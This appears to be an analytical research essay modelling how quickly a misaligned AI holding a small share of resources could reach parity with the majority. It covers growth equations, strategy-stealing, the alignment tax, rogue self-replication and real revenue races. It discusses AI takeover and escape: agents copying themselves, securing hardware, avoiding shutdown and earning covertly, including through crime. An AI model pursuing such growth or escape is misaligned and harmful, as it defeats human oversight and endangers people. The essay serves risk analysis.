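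In a reply to the post, Daniel Kokotajlo argued that Davidson gave too much weight to diffusion, because people leak, spy and take products apart at human speed. If one country's AI systems were advancing technology at 100 times the normal pace, its rivals would still need as long as ever to work out how a new product was made, and by then the product would be obsolete. Leaks would also become rarer as AI systems replaced the employees who knew the secrets. Kokotajlo concluded that even a small country could outgrow the rest of the world with a head start of years, or perhaps months, if nobody attacked it or imposed a strong embargo.

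Davidson answered that if AI speeds up invention a hundredfold, it should speed up copying just as much, because a copier solves an easier version of the same problem. Kokotajlo agreed that this would be true if the copiers had equally good AI, but said they wouldn't have it in time. So they disagree mainly about how far behind everyone else would be. Kokotajlo also considered an example in which Israel has a six-month lead and 5% of the world's computing power, but withdrew those numbers because the United States, with over ten times as much, would catch up quickly.

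The size-dependent equation gives a rough idea of how long such a head start would have to last. In this example, the rest of the world initially grows 3% a year, and a small country is 100 times as efficient.

| Starting share | Years to parity if p = 0 | Years to parity if p = 0.5 | Years to parity if p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.0 | 2.3 | 6.1 |
| 1% | 1.5 | 6.0 | 33 |

A six-month lead is too short in every case. Kokotajlo could be right that a lead of months is enough only if the leader's advantage kept growing well beyond a hundredfold, or if the leader used its head start to sabotage the others, which he thinks it might well do.

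### A model of leads that widen or fade

An economist at RAND, a US research organisation, has built a model in which a lead can go either way. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, divides the world into a leader and a follower and tracks three gaps between them: how good their AI technology is, how widely they deploy it, and how much hardware they have. Each gap is the logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's. The leader begins with a head start that lasts between three months and two years and then fades. After that, if there is plenty of hardware, two equations decide what happens:

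yearly change in technology gap = λx × technology gap + β × deployment gap

yearly change in deployment gap = ρ × technology gap + λz × deployment gap

Each λ is the rate at which one gap would grow or shrink without the other's influence. A negative λx means that the follower catches up by copying, and a value of −0.14 would halve the technology gap in about five years. A positive λx means that better AI speeds up the development of still better AI. The other two numbers link the gaps. β is how much the leader learns from using AI widely, and ρ is how strongly better AI increases its use.

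The lead widens if either of these conditions holds:

λx + λz > 0, or β × ρ > λx × λz

The first covers AI that improves itself faster than catch-up forces can act. The second allows divergence even when both gaps would fade on their own, because use improves the technology and better technology brings more use. In one of Sytsma's examples, both λs are −0.25, β is 0.05 and ρ is 0.1. The loop's strength, βρ, is 0.005, while the strength of the forces that close the gaps, the product of the two λs, is 0.0625, so the lead fades. In another example, both λs are −0.2, but β and ρ are both 0.9. The loop's strength is then 0.81 against 0.04 for the forces that close the gaps, so the lead explodes.

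A hardware shortage limits how far the leader can push deployment, but a richer leader can also afford more new hardware, so the follower may not catch up. The lead can still widen when β × μ > λx × (λh + μ), where μ is the strength of this reinvestment and λh is the tendency of the hardware gap to fade.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, with 500 for each combination of four head-start lengths and two speeds at which investment responds to productivity. Each run drew random values uniformly from wide ranges. The income gap between leader and follower eventually closed in about 21% of runs and widened in the other 79%. In 51% of all runs, the leader's income reached at least 100 times the follower's. In the remaining 28%, the gap widened so slowly that the leader was on average only about 30% richer at the end. A longer head start hardly changed how often the gap widened, but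 it made extreme gaps more common. When investment responded quickly, the share of runs with extreme gaps rose from 46% with a three-month head start to 62% with a two-year one.

These percentages depend heavily on the ranges Sytsma chose for the parameters, so they are not real-world probabilities, and Sytsma doesn't present them as forecasts. Sytsma drew λx from between −0.30 and 0.50, so technology was self-reinforcing from the start in about five eighths of the runs. Those runs produced 96% of the extreme gaps. In the other runs, the product of the two λs could be at most 0.108, while the product of β and ρ averaged 0.25. No data exist for β or ρ, and Sytsma let each take any value from 0 to 1. Someone who assumed that learning from deployment was weak would find far fewer runs that diverge.

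The results about late action are more informative, because they compare runs that had already diverged. Sytsma took every run that ended in a 100-fold gap, went back to the moment when the leader first became five times richer, and let the follower try to slow the leader down. The more forceful of two policies, "full-stack denial", restricts chips, infrastructure and the leader's ability to learn from deployment. At its strongest, it prevented a 100-fold gap in 93% of the runs without self-reinforcing technology (only about 80 runs) but in 12% of the runs with it. Acting before the gap reached fivefold raised that 12% to about 25%. The other policy was to try to keep the leader's AI out of foreign markets. Even at full strength, it prevented only 1% of the 100-fold gaps in runs with self-reinforcing technology.

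The model leaves out alignment failures, misuse, loss of control and explicit trade between the blocs. Its AI systems reliably do what their operators want, so no misaligned challenger could arise in either bloc. Its equations are still useful for thinking about a challenger if the majority is treated as the leader. Sytsma points out that a leader with 100 times the follower's income, investing 10% of it in hardware, spends as much each year as the follower produces in ten years. A challenger with 1% of resources starts in roughly the follower's position.

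### What access to the majority is worth to a 1% challenger

Copying alone can make a challenger as productive as the majority, but not as large. A short companion post to Sytsma's report, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, uses the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that in January 2025 seemed to match the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The post points out that a country can catch up in capability without catching up in economic results. Similarly, a challenger that copied all the majority's methods would match its efficiency but still have only 1% of the chips.

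Copying also yields less as the copier gets closer. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a country that trails the leader in AI capability and advances through its own research and through diffusion, which closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month. In an illustrative calibration with a follower six months behind, diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's progress at first. If the leader stops completely, the follower still takes 12 months to catch up, because it has less to copy as the gap shrinks and has to close the rest of the gap through its own research. Diffusion can therefore keep a challenger close behind the majority, but the challenger needs some advantage of its own to overtake.

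Access to the majority's economy makes the necessary advantage much smaller. A simple extension of the growth equation adds a fraction d of the majority's holdings to the challenger's own:

challenger's growth rate = k × (own holdings + d × majority's holdings)^p

If d is 0, the challenger is cut off and has to develop everything itself, while if d is 1, it benefits from the majority's size as much as the majority does. The table gives the efficiency advantage the challenger needs.

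| Access (d) | From 1%, p = 0.5 | From 1%, p = 1 | From 0.1%, p = 0.5 | From 0.1%, p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 99 | 32 | 999 |
| 1% | 7.1 | 50 | 9.5 | 91 |
| 10% | 3.0 | 9.1 | 3.1 | 9.9 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Even 10% access cuts the requirement at p = 1 from 99 to 9 for a 1% challenger, and from 999 to 10 for a 0.1% challenger. The challenger's starting share then hardly matters, because nearly all the scale it benefits from belongs to someone else. It gets this access through the chips it buys, the models and research it copies, and its customers. With full access, a 1% challenger would keep its share indefinitely if it were equally efficient, and would gain on the majority if it had any advantage.

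Exclusion is therefore a powerful defence if p is well above 0. If the majority refused to trade with a 1% holder, it would lose very little and the holder would lose nearly everything. But individual sellers have too little reason to refuse, because a firm that sells chips to the challenger keeps the whole profit, while everyone shares the harm from a stronger challenger. Davidson describes the same problem for countries.

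The majority benefits from its size only if its members share technology and trade with one another. If it split into 99 isolated groups, each the size of the challenger, none would outgrow an equally efficient challenger, whatever the value of p. Forethought raises a related worry about blocs. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later outgrow the remaining 25, and partners who foresee this may be reluctant to form the first bloc. Davidson thinks a common ideology or a strong government could hold a bloc together.

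Openness also makes p hard to measure. When everyone can buy the same machines and copy the same ideas, small holders grow about as fast as large ones, so p looks like 0 even if the economy as a whole has strong increasing returns. A challenger's past growth in an open market is therefore poor evidence of how it would grow if cut off from those machines and ideas. If the majority is expected to notice the challenger, an estimate of the time to parity should use a high d until the likely date of discovery and a low d afterwards.

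## Estimating the challenger's growth edge

The growth edge can't be looked up, because nobody has measured how fast a misaligned AI's holdings grow. An estimator can, however, split a holder's growth rate into parts and judge each one separately:

growth rate = return on resources × fraction reinvested − losses

The return is a year's income per unit of resources. The fraction reinvested is the share of that income spent on more of the same resource, and the losses are the share of the resources that wears out, breaks or disappears in a year. If an owner of chips earns 60% of the chips' price in a year, spends 80% of that income on more chips and loses 10% of its stock, its growth rate is 0.60 × 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.38 a year. For each of the three, the estimator asks whether a misaligned challenger would do better or worse than the majority.

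### The case for no edge

A sensible first guess for the challenger's growth edge is zero, based on Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption. If each of the majority's 99 coalitions earns, reinvests and loses as much as the challenger does, all hundred parties grow at the same rate and the challenger's share stays at 1%.

"Strategy stealing" is a term from game theory and involves no theft. Christiano explained that an aligned AI wouldn't have to watch the misaligned one, because it could use the same procedure to find a good strategy. The strategy-stealing assumption is most convincing for money and hardware. An aligned AI can run the same business as a misaligned one and pay the profits into a different bank account. People can decide later what to do with the money, which is why he calls this influence flexible.

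Copying strategies works better for a majority than for a minority. For example, working with people who share your values is a good strategy, but only people whose values are common enough can use it. Some strategies can't be copied at all. Christiano imagines a parliament whose obscure rules happen to favour one set of values. The other side's only remedy might be to set up a different parliament.

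His eleven exceptions affect different parts of the growth formula, and several affect none of them.

| What it changes | Exception | Christiano's view of it |
|---|---|---|
| Return | People can build capable AI but can't align it | The most important failure |
| Return | Institutions work better when their goals are easy to measure | Real, but less worrying than AI alignment |
| Return | AIs with easily stated goals cooperate more easily | Probably not a big problem |
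| Return | Reckless actors use productive but dangerous methods | Probably not a big deal |
| Reinvestment | People want other things besides future influence | A one-time advantage for the AI |
| Losses | Humans are fragile and need protection | Could favour either side |
| Losses | Opponents can manipulate the people an AI serves | Could become a huge liability |
| Who belongs to which side | Some values spread more easily by persuasion | More important than fragility |
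| Who belongs to which side | Values drift between generations | Large in the past, less worrying now |
| How the sides divide the total | A minority makes threats that a majority can't copy | Could be a big deal |
| Nothing obvious | Our world may matter partly through simulations | Doesn't clearly break the assumption |

Some of these don't belong in a growth rate. In Christiano's threat example, a group with 1% of resources threatens to destroy the world unless it gets half. If the threat works, the group goes from 1% to 50% without growing. An estimator should give such an event its own probability, as with the other shortcuts to power.

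Wei Dai, who had suggested two of the exceptions, saw a deeper tension in the whole approach. An aligned AI of the kind Christiano wants respects its users' wishes and lets them correct it, but users misjudge what is useful and can't follow very complex plans. Wei Dai compared them to someone playing chess against a superhuman machine. The player may notice that the machine is taking better positions but can't stop it except by letting another machine, one that plays only to win, choose every move.

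Christiano replied that users could give a broad instruction, such as to acquire influence they can use later, and leave the AI to work out how. If they expected other parties' resources to prove more useful, their AI would pursue those too. Wei Dai still didn't see how this would work, since the aligned AI lacks the definite goal that a misaligned AI can plan backwards from.

For a calculation in chips or money, Christiano has the better argument. People can see that chips are valuable without superhuman insight, and the majority is already buying them very quickly. Wei Dai's objection is stronger for resources whose value is hard to see in advance, such as a strategic location or a technology that takes years to develop. Part of the objection applies to every resource, because people slow their side down if they insist on understanding each step before approving it.

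### How much each side reinvests

Suppose that both sides earn a continuous 100% a year on their resources and lose nothing, but the challenger reinvests 90% of its income and the majority only 50%. They grow at rates of 0.90 and 0.50, so the edge is 0.40. Parity takes about 11 and a half years from a 1% share and 17 from 0.1%. (If income arrived once a year instead, the two sides would multiply their holdings by 1.9 and 1.5, and parity from 1% would take 19 years.)

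The same difference in thrift produces a much smaller edge when returns are low.

| Return on resources | Growth edge | Years to parity from 1% | Years to parity from 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.02 | 230 | 345 |
| 30% | 0.12 | 38 | 58 |
| 100% | 0.40 | 11 | 17 |
| 200% | 0.80 | 6 | 9 |

Because of its thrift, the challenger therefore grows 1.8 times as fast as the majority in every row. The majority doubles about eight times before a challenger that starts with 1% of the resources reaches parity.

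As in Lo and Zhao's example, the edge doesn't depend on returns if people consume a fraction of their wealth rather than of their income. An investor who keeps 99% of their wealth each year has an edge of ln(0.99 / 0.95), or 0.041, over one who keeps 95% and earns the same return. With that edge, an investor who starts with 1% of the total wealth needs 111 years to catch up with one who starts with the other 99%.

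The economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley have studied market selection, the process that determines which investors end up with the wealth. In their models of complete markets, where people can trade on every possible event, investors' long-run survival depends on how patient they are and how accurate their beliefs are. An impatient investor can survive alongside a patient one only by forecasting better. A misaligned AI with no use for luxuries would be very patient, but its forecasts might be worse than the majority's if it was running an older model.

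Patience also helps the thrifty members of the majority, so an average over the whole majority can be misleading. In the first illustration, the majority's average would still be 50% if a tenth of it reinvested 90% of its income, like the challenger, and the rest reinvested just under 46%. But after eleven and a half years the challenger would have 9% instead of 50%. Its share could never pass 9.2%, because the savers in the majority started with 9.9 times as much and grow equally fast.

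This is why Christiano considers the AI's greater interest in the future a one-time advantage. Humans who save a tenth of their resources for the long run, and let that tenth compound, fall behind once and then keep pace. He adds that the majority could recover some of the loss by taxing savers. Wei Dai answered that humanity could lose much of the future's potential value even if the advantage is one-time. Both points can be true, but only Christiano's concerns the time to parity. His point depends on a large group in the majority saving that much and earning the same return.

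In AI hardware, outside investment currently lets the majority invest more than it earns, while a challenger that can't raise capital can invest only what it earns. If both sides earned 60% on their chips, and the majority invested 150% of its income while the challenger invested 100%, their growth rates would be 0.90 and 0.60, giving the challenger an edge of −0.30. Outside money can't flow in at this pace forever, so the comparison may reverse when the boom ends.

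### Values that favour expansion

In a 2025 talk called *Can goodness compete?*, Joe Carlsmith takes the argument about thrift to its limit by imagining "locust-like" agents that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. An AI that wants paperclips eventually has to stop expanding and make some. It also has a reason to make a deal with its rivals, because a wasteful race leaves less material for paperclips. Locusts have no such reason, and in Carlsmith's example they would burn most of a galaxy to reach the next one about 1% faster.

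Nobody else would want to copy that strategy, so the strategy-stealing assumption fails. Carlsmith suspects that competition pushes all agents a little toward valuing growth for its own sake, since doing so gives them a slight advantage. The classic remedy is to stop locust-like agents from arising or growing large. He thinks the best futures would probably need a good deal of this prevention, which frightens him because it could require oppressive top-down control.

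A commenter on the talk was less worried. They thought there was perhaps an 80% chance that defence is easier than attack in space, in which case locusts couldn't take what others already held. Carlsmith said that much depends on the physics of space colonisation, in which he claims no expertise.

The argument concerns the very long run and adds little to an estimate for the next few decades. If a challenger with a 1% share had a growth rate 1% higher than the majority's (for example, 1.01 against 1.00), the majority would have to double 663 times before the challenger caught up, which no economy could do. Expansionist values matter sooner only if they bring a much larger advantage, for instance because the majority spends most of its income on other things.

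### The alignment tax

An alignment tax lowers the majority's return. Carlsmith distinguishes the part that comes from getting an AI to pursue the values someone has chosen from the part that comes from the values themselves, such as a refusal to lie, cheat or steal. Better alignment methods could remove the first part, but a side that won't steal would still forgo whatever it could have gained by stealing.

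To turn a tax into an edge, suppose it takes a fraction τ of the growth rate that the majority would otherwise have had. The majority's observed rate m is what remains after the tax. If a challenger is the same in every other respect but pays no tax, it grows at m / (1 − τ), which gives

growth edge = m × τ / (1 − τ)

If a majority triples its holdings each year after tax, its growth rate is 1.10. To reach parity in three years from a 1% share, the challenger needs an edge of 1.53 and therefore a growth rate of 2.63, which multiplies its holdings 14-fold each year. The tax would have to be 1 − 1.10 / 2.63, or 58%. From a 0.1% share, the challenger would have to grow 30-fold each year and the tax would have to be 68%.

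| Years to parity | Tax needed from 1% if the majority triples | Tax needed from 0.1% if the majority triples | Tax needed from 1% if the majority grows 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 58% | 68% | 85% |
| 5 | 46% | 56% | 78% |
| 10 | 29% | 39% | 64% |
| 20 | 17% | 24% | 47% |

If the majority triples each year and the tax is 5%, a challenger with 1% of resources needs 80 years to catch up. The race in which the challenger quadruples and the majority triples corresponds to a tax of 21%. For a takeover within a few years, the tax would have to cut the majority's growth rate by around half or more, and companies would then have a strong incentive to avoid it. If they did, the majority would keep its growth rate, but some of its AI systems might become misaligned, and it could lose its lead more directly that way.

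Lower performance doesn't always mean slower growth, either. Suppose the majority's aligned model gets 20% less work out of each chip. If earnings pay for new chips, the majority's return falls and the challenger gains an edge every year. But if investors decide how many chips to buy and don't react to the difference, both sides' stocks grow as before. The majority's lead in useful work then shrinks once, by a fifth, so the challenger needs a third of a relative doubling less to overtake it.

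A constant delay also sets a group back only once, as with open-weight models that stay four months behind. If safety tests hold back every new model by two months, the majority stays two months behind where it would have been, and the gap widens only if the delays get longer. An estimator who hears that alignment carries a 20% penalty should therefore find out whether it reduces output or growth by that amount.

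A misaligned AI may not escape the tax completely, since it would have to align any successor that it trained.

### What hiding costs

Most of the challenger's handicaps also lower its return. It can't go to court if a customer refuses to pay. Sellers who suspect what they are dealing with may refuse to trade or charge more to cover the risk. To stay unnoticed, it also has to turn down profitable work that would attract attention.

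Handicaps like these can outweigh a much higher reinvestment rate. In the illustration where both sides earn 100%, the challenger reinvests 90% and the majority reinvests 50%. Suppose that customers pay the challenger half as much for the same work and that its chips cost a quarter more. Its return drops to 40%. If it also loses a tenth of its stock each year, it grows at 0.26 while the majority grows at 0.50, so its edge falls from 0.40 to −0.24.

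Bad prices hurt a tenant even more, because the extra rent comes out of a thin margin. Suppose a copy earns $3 an hour on a chip that rents for $1.95, roughly the price Anthropic paid in late 2024. That leaves $1.05 for expansion. If the challenger has to pay 30% more in rent, it has about 46 cents left, less than half as much.

Epoch AI puts the cost of a chip with its building at $50,000 and the rent at $17,000 a year. With these figures, we can roughly check how much an owner would need to earn. The next table leaves out electricity and assumes that a challenger reinvests 90% of its income, loses 10% of its chips each year and faces a majority that triples.

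| Challenger's income per chip | As a multiple of rent | Challenger's growth rate | Growth edge | Years to parity from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $17,000 | 1 | 0.21 | −0.89 | Never |
| $51,000 | 3 | 0.82 | −0.28 | Never |
| $85,000 | 5 | 1.43 | 0.33 | 14 |
| $170,000 | 10 | 2.96 | 1.86 | 2.5 |

The edge is zero at an income of about $67,000 a year, roughly four times the rent. Skilled work might pay more than that, but everyone else's AI could do it too, which the lower rows of the table don't account for. If chips earned ten times their rent, the majority's companies would make the same profits, investors would fund more chips, and competition would raise the rent, so the majority's growth rate wouldn't stay at 1.10. To keep a large edge, the challenger needs a source of income that the majority can't or won't use. Crime is the obvious candidate, but its proceeds probably don't rise in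 proportion to the number of chips, since victims run out or learn to protect themselves.

The challenger may also be stuck with an older model. *What if Agent 4 breaks out* compares four fictional accounts of AIs escaping human control. In one of the faster takeovers, the AI keeps improving inside the company that built it while escaped copies help from outside. In another, the escaped AI captures enormous amounts of hardware for its own training. Rogue AIs play only a minor role in a story where advanced AI requires huge amounts of computing power. These accounts are not evidence, but they rest on the reasonable assumption that a challenger without access to frontier training or a great deal of hardware would improve slowly.

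### How fast a population of rogue AIs might grow

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term *rogue replication* for AI agents that sustain their own population without authorisation by copying themselves, securing computing power and avoiding shutdown. The concern is several years old. According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), earlier versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety policies listed autonomous replication as a capability that called for safeguards.

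Capability has risen quickly since then. The same paper cites AISI's finding that measured self-replication ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, though AISI saw no model try it spontaneously. In October 2026 Anthropic warned that small models might be able to copy themselves on small devices within months, as ABC News reported in *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026). Anthropic also said such a replicator would be hard to shut down. In Anthropic's tests, which were simplified and left out some security steps, GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete the whole process, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026).

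A population of small models on ordinary devices could be very large and still have little computing power, so counting the models would overstate the population's strength.

There have also been real incidents, but nobody has a growth rate to measure. ABC News reported in *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026) that runaway agents reached the internet over the summer and, in at least one case, coordinated there. In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) sorted such activity into four types and found that AI agents had already broken into outside systems and out of their own. Full escape and insider infiltration were still hypothetical in October.

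Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, offer a simple model of what would happen after an escape. It has the same structure as the formula for growth in resources, with new members in place of reinvested income:

growth rate = (κ × p − μ) / τ

Here p is the chance that an attempt to add members succeeds, κ is the number added per existing member when it succeeds, μ is the fraction of members lost during an attempt, and τ is the time an attempt takes, not a tax. The population grows only if p is greater than μ / κ.

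If the agents work separately, p depends only on how capable each one is. If they pool their work, p also rises with population size. That creates a threshold size below which the population dies out and above which it takes off, even though the individual agents are no more capable. Ecologists call this the strong Allee effect, after Warder Allee, who found with a colleague in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone.

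In an example with invented numbers, a population makes one attempt to grow each month. A success increases the population by half, and the population loses a tenth of its members each month. A population of 100 succeeds 10% of the time, and every doubling in size cuts the chance of failure by 13%.

| Members | Chance of success | Growth rate per month | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | −0.05 | Halves in 14 months |
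| 180 | 20% | 0 | Stays the same |
| 1,000 | 43% | 0.12 | Doubles in 6 months |
| 10,000 | 64% | 0.22 | Doubles in 3 months |

An investigator who saw only the group of 100 would conclude that the challenger had a negative edge and was no threat. Crawley and Tanaka therefore argue that tests on a few agents can't show that a large population would be safe, and they want developers to add agents gradually and measure how ability changes with population size. Under the model, a handful of escaped copies might also fail where thousands would succeed. Faster removal by the majority would raise the threshold.

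Crawley and Tanaka present this as a toy theory that can't make precise predictions. It assumes that chips and other resources never run short and that a large population loses the same fraction of its members as a small one. Both assumptions probably overstate how easily large populations grow, since ten thousand agents looking for hardware are easier to notice than a hundred.

### The rate implied by a fictional timeline

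*AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* is a work of fiction that gives figures for the growth of a rogue AI population. It branches off from *AI 2027*, a scenario about a fictional AI company, OpenBrain. In this branch, rogue AIs begin to spread in mid-2026 after someone releases a sufficiently capable model for anyone to download. About 100,000 rogue instances are running by November 2026 and about a million by April 2027.

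A tenfold rise in five months is 3.3 doublings, or one every six and a half weeks, which is a continuous growth rate of 5.5 per year. Against a majority whose chips triple annually, that would be an edge of 4.4, far larger than any other estimate here. With that edge, a 1% holder would reach parity in just over a year and a 0.1% holder in about 19 months.

The story's rate is a poor guide to one challenger's growth. It includes a steady supply of new AIs as well as the growth of the existing population, because people deliberately launch many of the rogue AIs with starting money and governments launch others for cyberwarfare. The rogue AIs also don't form a single side with a common plan. In November, 70% just earn money, 20% work on cyberwarfare, 7% have miscellaneous goals, and only 3%, about 3,000 instances, pursue destructive ends. Most of those that just earn money pay some of it to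 the people who deployed them, so they reinvest less than they could.

The real world is also behind the story's calendar, given that full escape was still hypothetical a month before the 100,000 instances were due.

The story's author expects the rapid growth to level off because of bottlenecks, and wrote in a comment that the population would reach a few million instances at most. By then most of the rogue AIs run a stolen model called Agent-2, which is about as good as a human at many tasks but so large that each copy needs a lot of hardware. At one doubling every six and a half weeks, a million instances would become three million in under two and a half months, so the fast phase would be nearly over by April.

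Li and Bye estimate that the world's new chips could run agents equivalent to 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. If an employee works 40 hours a week, that is roughly 33 million to 170 million agents working around the clock. A million rogue instances would be about 0.6% to 3% of that total, and three million would be about 2% to 9%. The real shares in April 2027 would be somewhat higher, because the estimate includes chips that factories won't produce until later that year. On the author's own assumptions, a population that doubles every six or seven weeks still remains well short of parity. A smaller model would allow more copies on the same hardware, but each would probably earn less and be easier for the majority's systems to outcompete.

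## Checking the edge against real overtakings

Nobody has measured a misaligned AI catching up with a majority, but good figures exist for other small holders that gained on larger ones, including a company, several countries and a virus. For each, we can project a constant growth edge forward and compare the result with what happened.

### Anthropic and OpenAI

At the start of 2025, OpenAI's revenue was about five and a half times Anthropic's, but fifteen months later Anthropic's was larger. Analysts compare the companies by *run rate*, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts Anthropic's run rate at $1 billion at the start of 2025 and the two companies' combined run rate at $6.5 billion, which leaves $5.5 billion for OpenAI.

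Early in 2026, Epoch AI fitted an exponential trend to each company's run rate, starting from when it first reported $1 billion. Anthropic's was growing tenfold a year and OpenAI's 3.4-fold. The two trends met in August 2026, at about $43 billion. The parity formula gives almost the same date:

growth edge = ln(10 / 3.4) = 1.08

T = ln(5.5) / 1.08 = 1.58 years

That is 19 months from the start of 2025, or the end of July 2026, with each company at about $38 billion.

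Epoch AI's 90% interval for the crossing ran from February 2026 to April 2027 and covered only statistical noise in the data. There was some evidence that Anthropic had slowed to sevenfold growth after July 2025, which would have moved the crossing to December 2026. The companies reportedly expected even slower growth. The next table shows what each assumption implied at the end of 2025, when Anthropic had a run rate of $9 billion and OpenAI about $21 billion, a gap ratio of 2.3.

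| Assumption | Anthropic multiplies yearly by | OpenAI multiplies yearly by | Growth edge | Crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend since each reached $1 billion | 10 | 3.4 | 1.08 | October 2026 |
| Anthropic's trend since July 2025 | 7 | 3.4 | 0.72 | March 2027 |
| The companies' own expectations | 4 | 2.2 | 0.60 | Mid-2027 |

(The first two dates are later than Epoch AI's because Anthropic ended 2025 slightly below its trend line and OpenAI slightly above.)

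Anthropic's run rate overtook OpenAI's months before any of these dates. On 6 April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that its run rate had passed $30 billion. It had been $19 billion about a month earlier, according to The Information, a technology news site, while OpenAI's had topped $25 billion at the end of February. Anthropic therefore overtook OpenAI in March or the first days of April, within Epoch AI's interval but four or five months before its central date.

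The forecast was reasonably close on the date even though the edge varied a lot. Anthropic gained more slowly than the trend in 2025, then more than tripled its run rate in a single quarter, a pace that would multiply revenue about a hundredfold in a year. You and Bye suggest that coding agents, AI systems that write software with little supervision, became good enough for many more customers around when Anthropic released its Opus 4.5 model in late 2025.

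One exceptional quarter could decide this race because the gap was so small. Closing a 5.5-fold gap takes about two and a half relative doublings, and closing a sixfold gap takes fewer than three, whereas a challenger with 1% of a resource needs 6.6. By the end of October 2026, Anthropic's run rate was $81 billion and OpenAI's was about $50 billion, so the ratio between them had risen about ninefold in 22 months. The same gain in ratio would raise a challenger's share from 1% to 8%, or from 0.1% to 0.9%. According to You and Bye, the two companies' growth is about as fast as, or faster than, that of any company of their size in history.

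Anthropic also overtook only one rival, not the rest of the market combined. You and Bye cite an estimate that the whole generative AI market was approaching $200 billion a year in August. Anthropic's $65 billion was about a third of that, so the rest of the market still earned about twice as much as Anthropic.

### What the accounts can hide

Anthropic and OpenAI count some sales differently. When a customer buys access to a model through a cloud platform such as Amazon's, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue, while OpenAI counts only what the platform passes on. This makes Anthropic look larger by comparison.

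The size of the effect in early April matters because the two run rates were close. *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* (龙, 2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's share prospectus, states that 47% of the company's 2025 revenue came through Amazon's and Google's clouds, which kept about 16 cents of each dollar of those sales. Subtracting their cut lowers Anthropic's 2025 revenue by about 8%. If the same proportions held in April, subtracting it would lower Anthropic's $30 billion run rate to $27.7 billion, still more than OpenAI's last reported figure.

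AlgeriaTech's *The Fastest Revenue Ramp in AI History* puts the difference at up to $8 billion, which would leave Anthropic with $22 billion and behind OpenAI. The prospectus is the better source, but the larger correction would hardly change the result. Anthropic's run rate passed $47 billion in May, as Willison (2026) noted from the company's announcement. Reducing that by the same fraction leaves about $34 billion, and OpenAI was probably still below $30 billion then. When one side is growing this fast, a 25% accounting error shifts the date of the overtaking by only a month or two.

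Applying a growth rate to the wrong starting figure can also cause errors. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’*, traces how two run rates for OpenAI, $50 billion and $70 billion, came to circulate for the same month. OpenAI's finance chief had said that the run rate grew 70% between the end of June and the end of September. An investor may have reached the higher number by adding 70% to the $40 billion that the press had recently reported for mid-August, which gives $68 billion. But the 70% applied to the June figure, which must have been about $29 billion. The $40 billion also included revenue from Microsoft's cloud that OpenAI had stopped receiving in the spring.

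The mistake hides a large gap between the two companies. Anthropic's run rate at the end of September was about $71 billion, which is 42% more than the other company's correct figure of $50 billion but roughly level with the mistaken figure of $70 billion.

A run rate is also a poor match for a year's actual revenue. Anthropic calculates its run rate by multiplying usage fees from the latest 28 days by 13 and adding twelve times its monthly subscription fees (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*). It ended 2025 with a run rate of $9 billion, but its revenue for the year was only $4.6 billion. Comparing one company's run rate with the other's annual revenue could therefore make the estimated starting ratio wrong by a factor of two.

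### The edge after the crossing

By autumn, both companies had slowed. *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra, shows that Anthropic's revenue rose 144% from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, but 47% from the second to the third. Anthropic has warned investors that its run rate growth will slow, perhaps sharply. OpenAI's revenue grew about 50% from the second quarter to the third, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). Its run rate then stayed at about $50 billion until the end of November, roughly 20% below the company's plan.

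The table converts these figures into growth edges. Each one assumes that the pace of its period lasted a full year.

| Period | Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Edge per year | Years to parity from 1% at that edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Run rate | $1 billion to $9 billion | $5.5 billion to $21 billion | 0.86 | 5.4 |
| January to March 2026 | Run rate | $9 billion to $30 billion | $21 billion to $25 billion | 4.1 | 1.1 |
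| August and September 2026 | Run rate | Up 9% | Up about 42% | −1.6 | Never |
| Second to third quarter of 2026 | Quarterly revenue | Up 47% | Up about 50% | About 0 | Never |
| October 2026 | Run rate | Up 14% | Flat | 1.6 | 2.9 |

The 42% is OpenAI's growth over two months, assuming the 70% it reported for the third quarter came at a steady pace. The 9% compares Anthropic's September figure with the $65 billion reported for the end of July in Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026).

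At the edge measured in March, a 1% holder would reach parity in just over a year, but at the edge measured in September it would lose ground. The third and fourth rows give different edges even though they cover overlapping months, partly because a quarter's revenue is a three-month total and a run rate reflects only the last few weeks. An edge from a single quarter is therefore of little use. The average over the 22 months was about 1.2 a year, and even that includes the burst at the start of 2026.

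The growth edge shrank for several reasons. Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, and OpenAI had released two competing products by May. According to Sacra, many companies use both and move their work to whichever has the better model at the time. Anthropic also cut its prices, which by its own estimate cost it about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters. OpenAI's growth also stalled in the autumn. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, relays a report that attributes the stall at least partly to the weak reception of OpenAI's new model, and describes growing competition from Google and Amazon.

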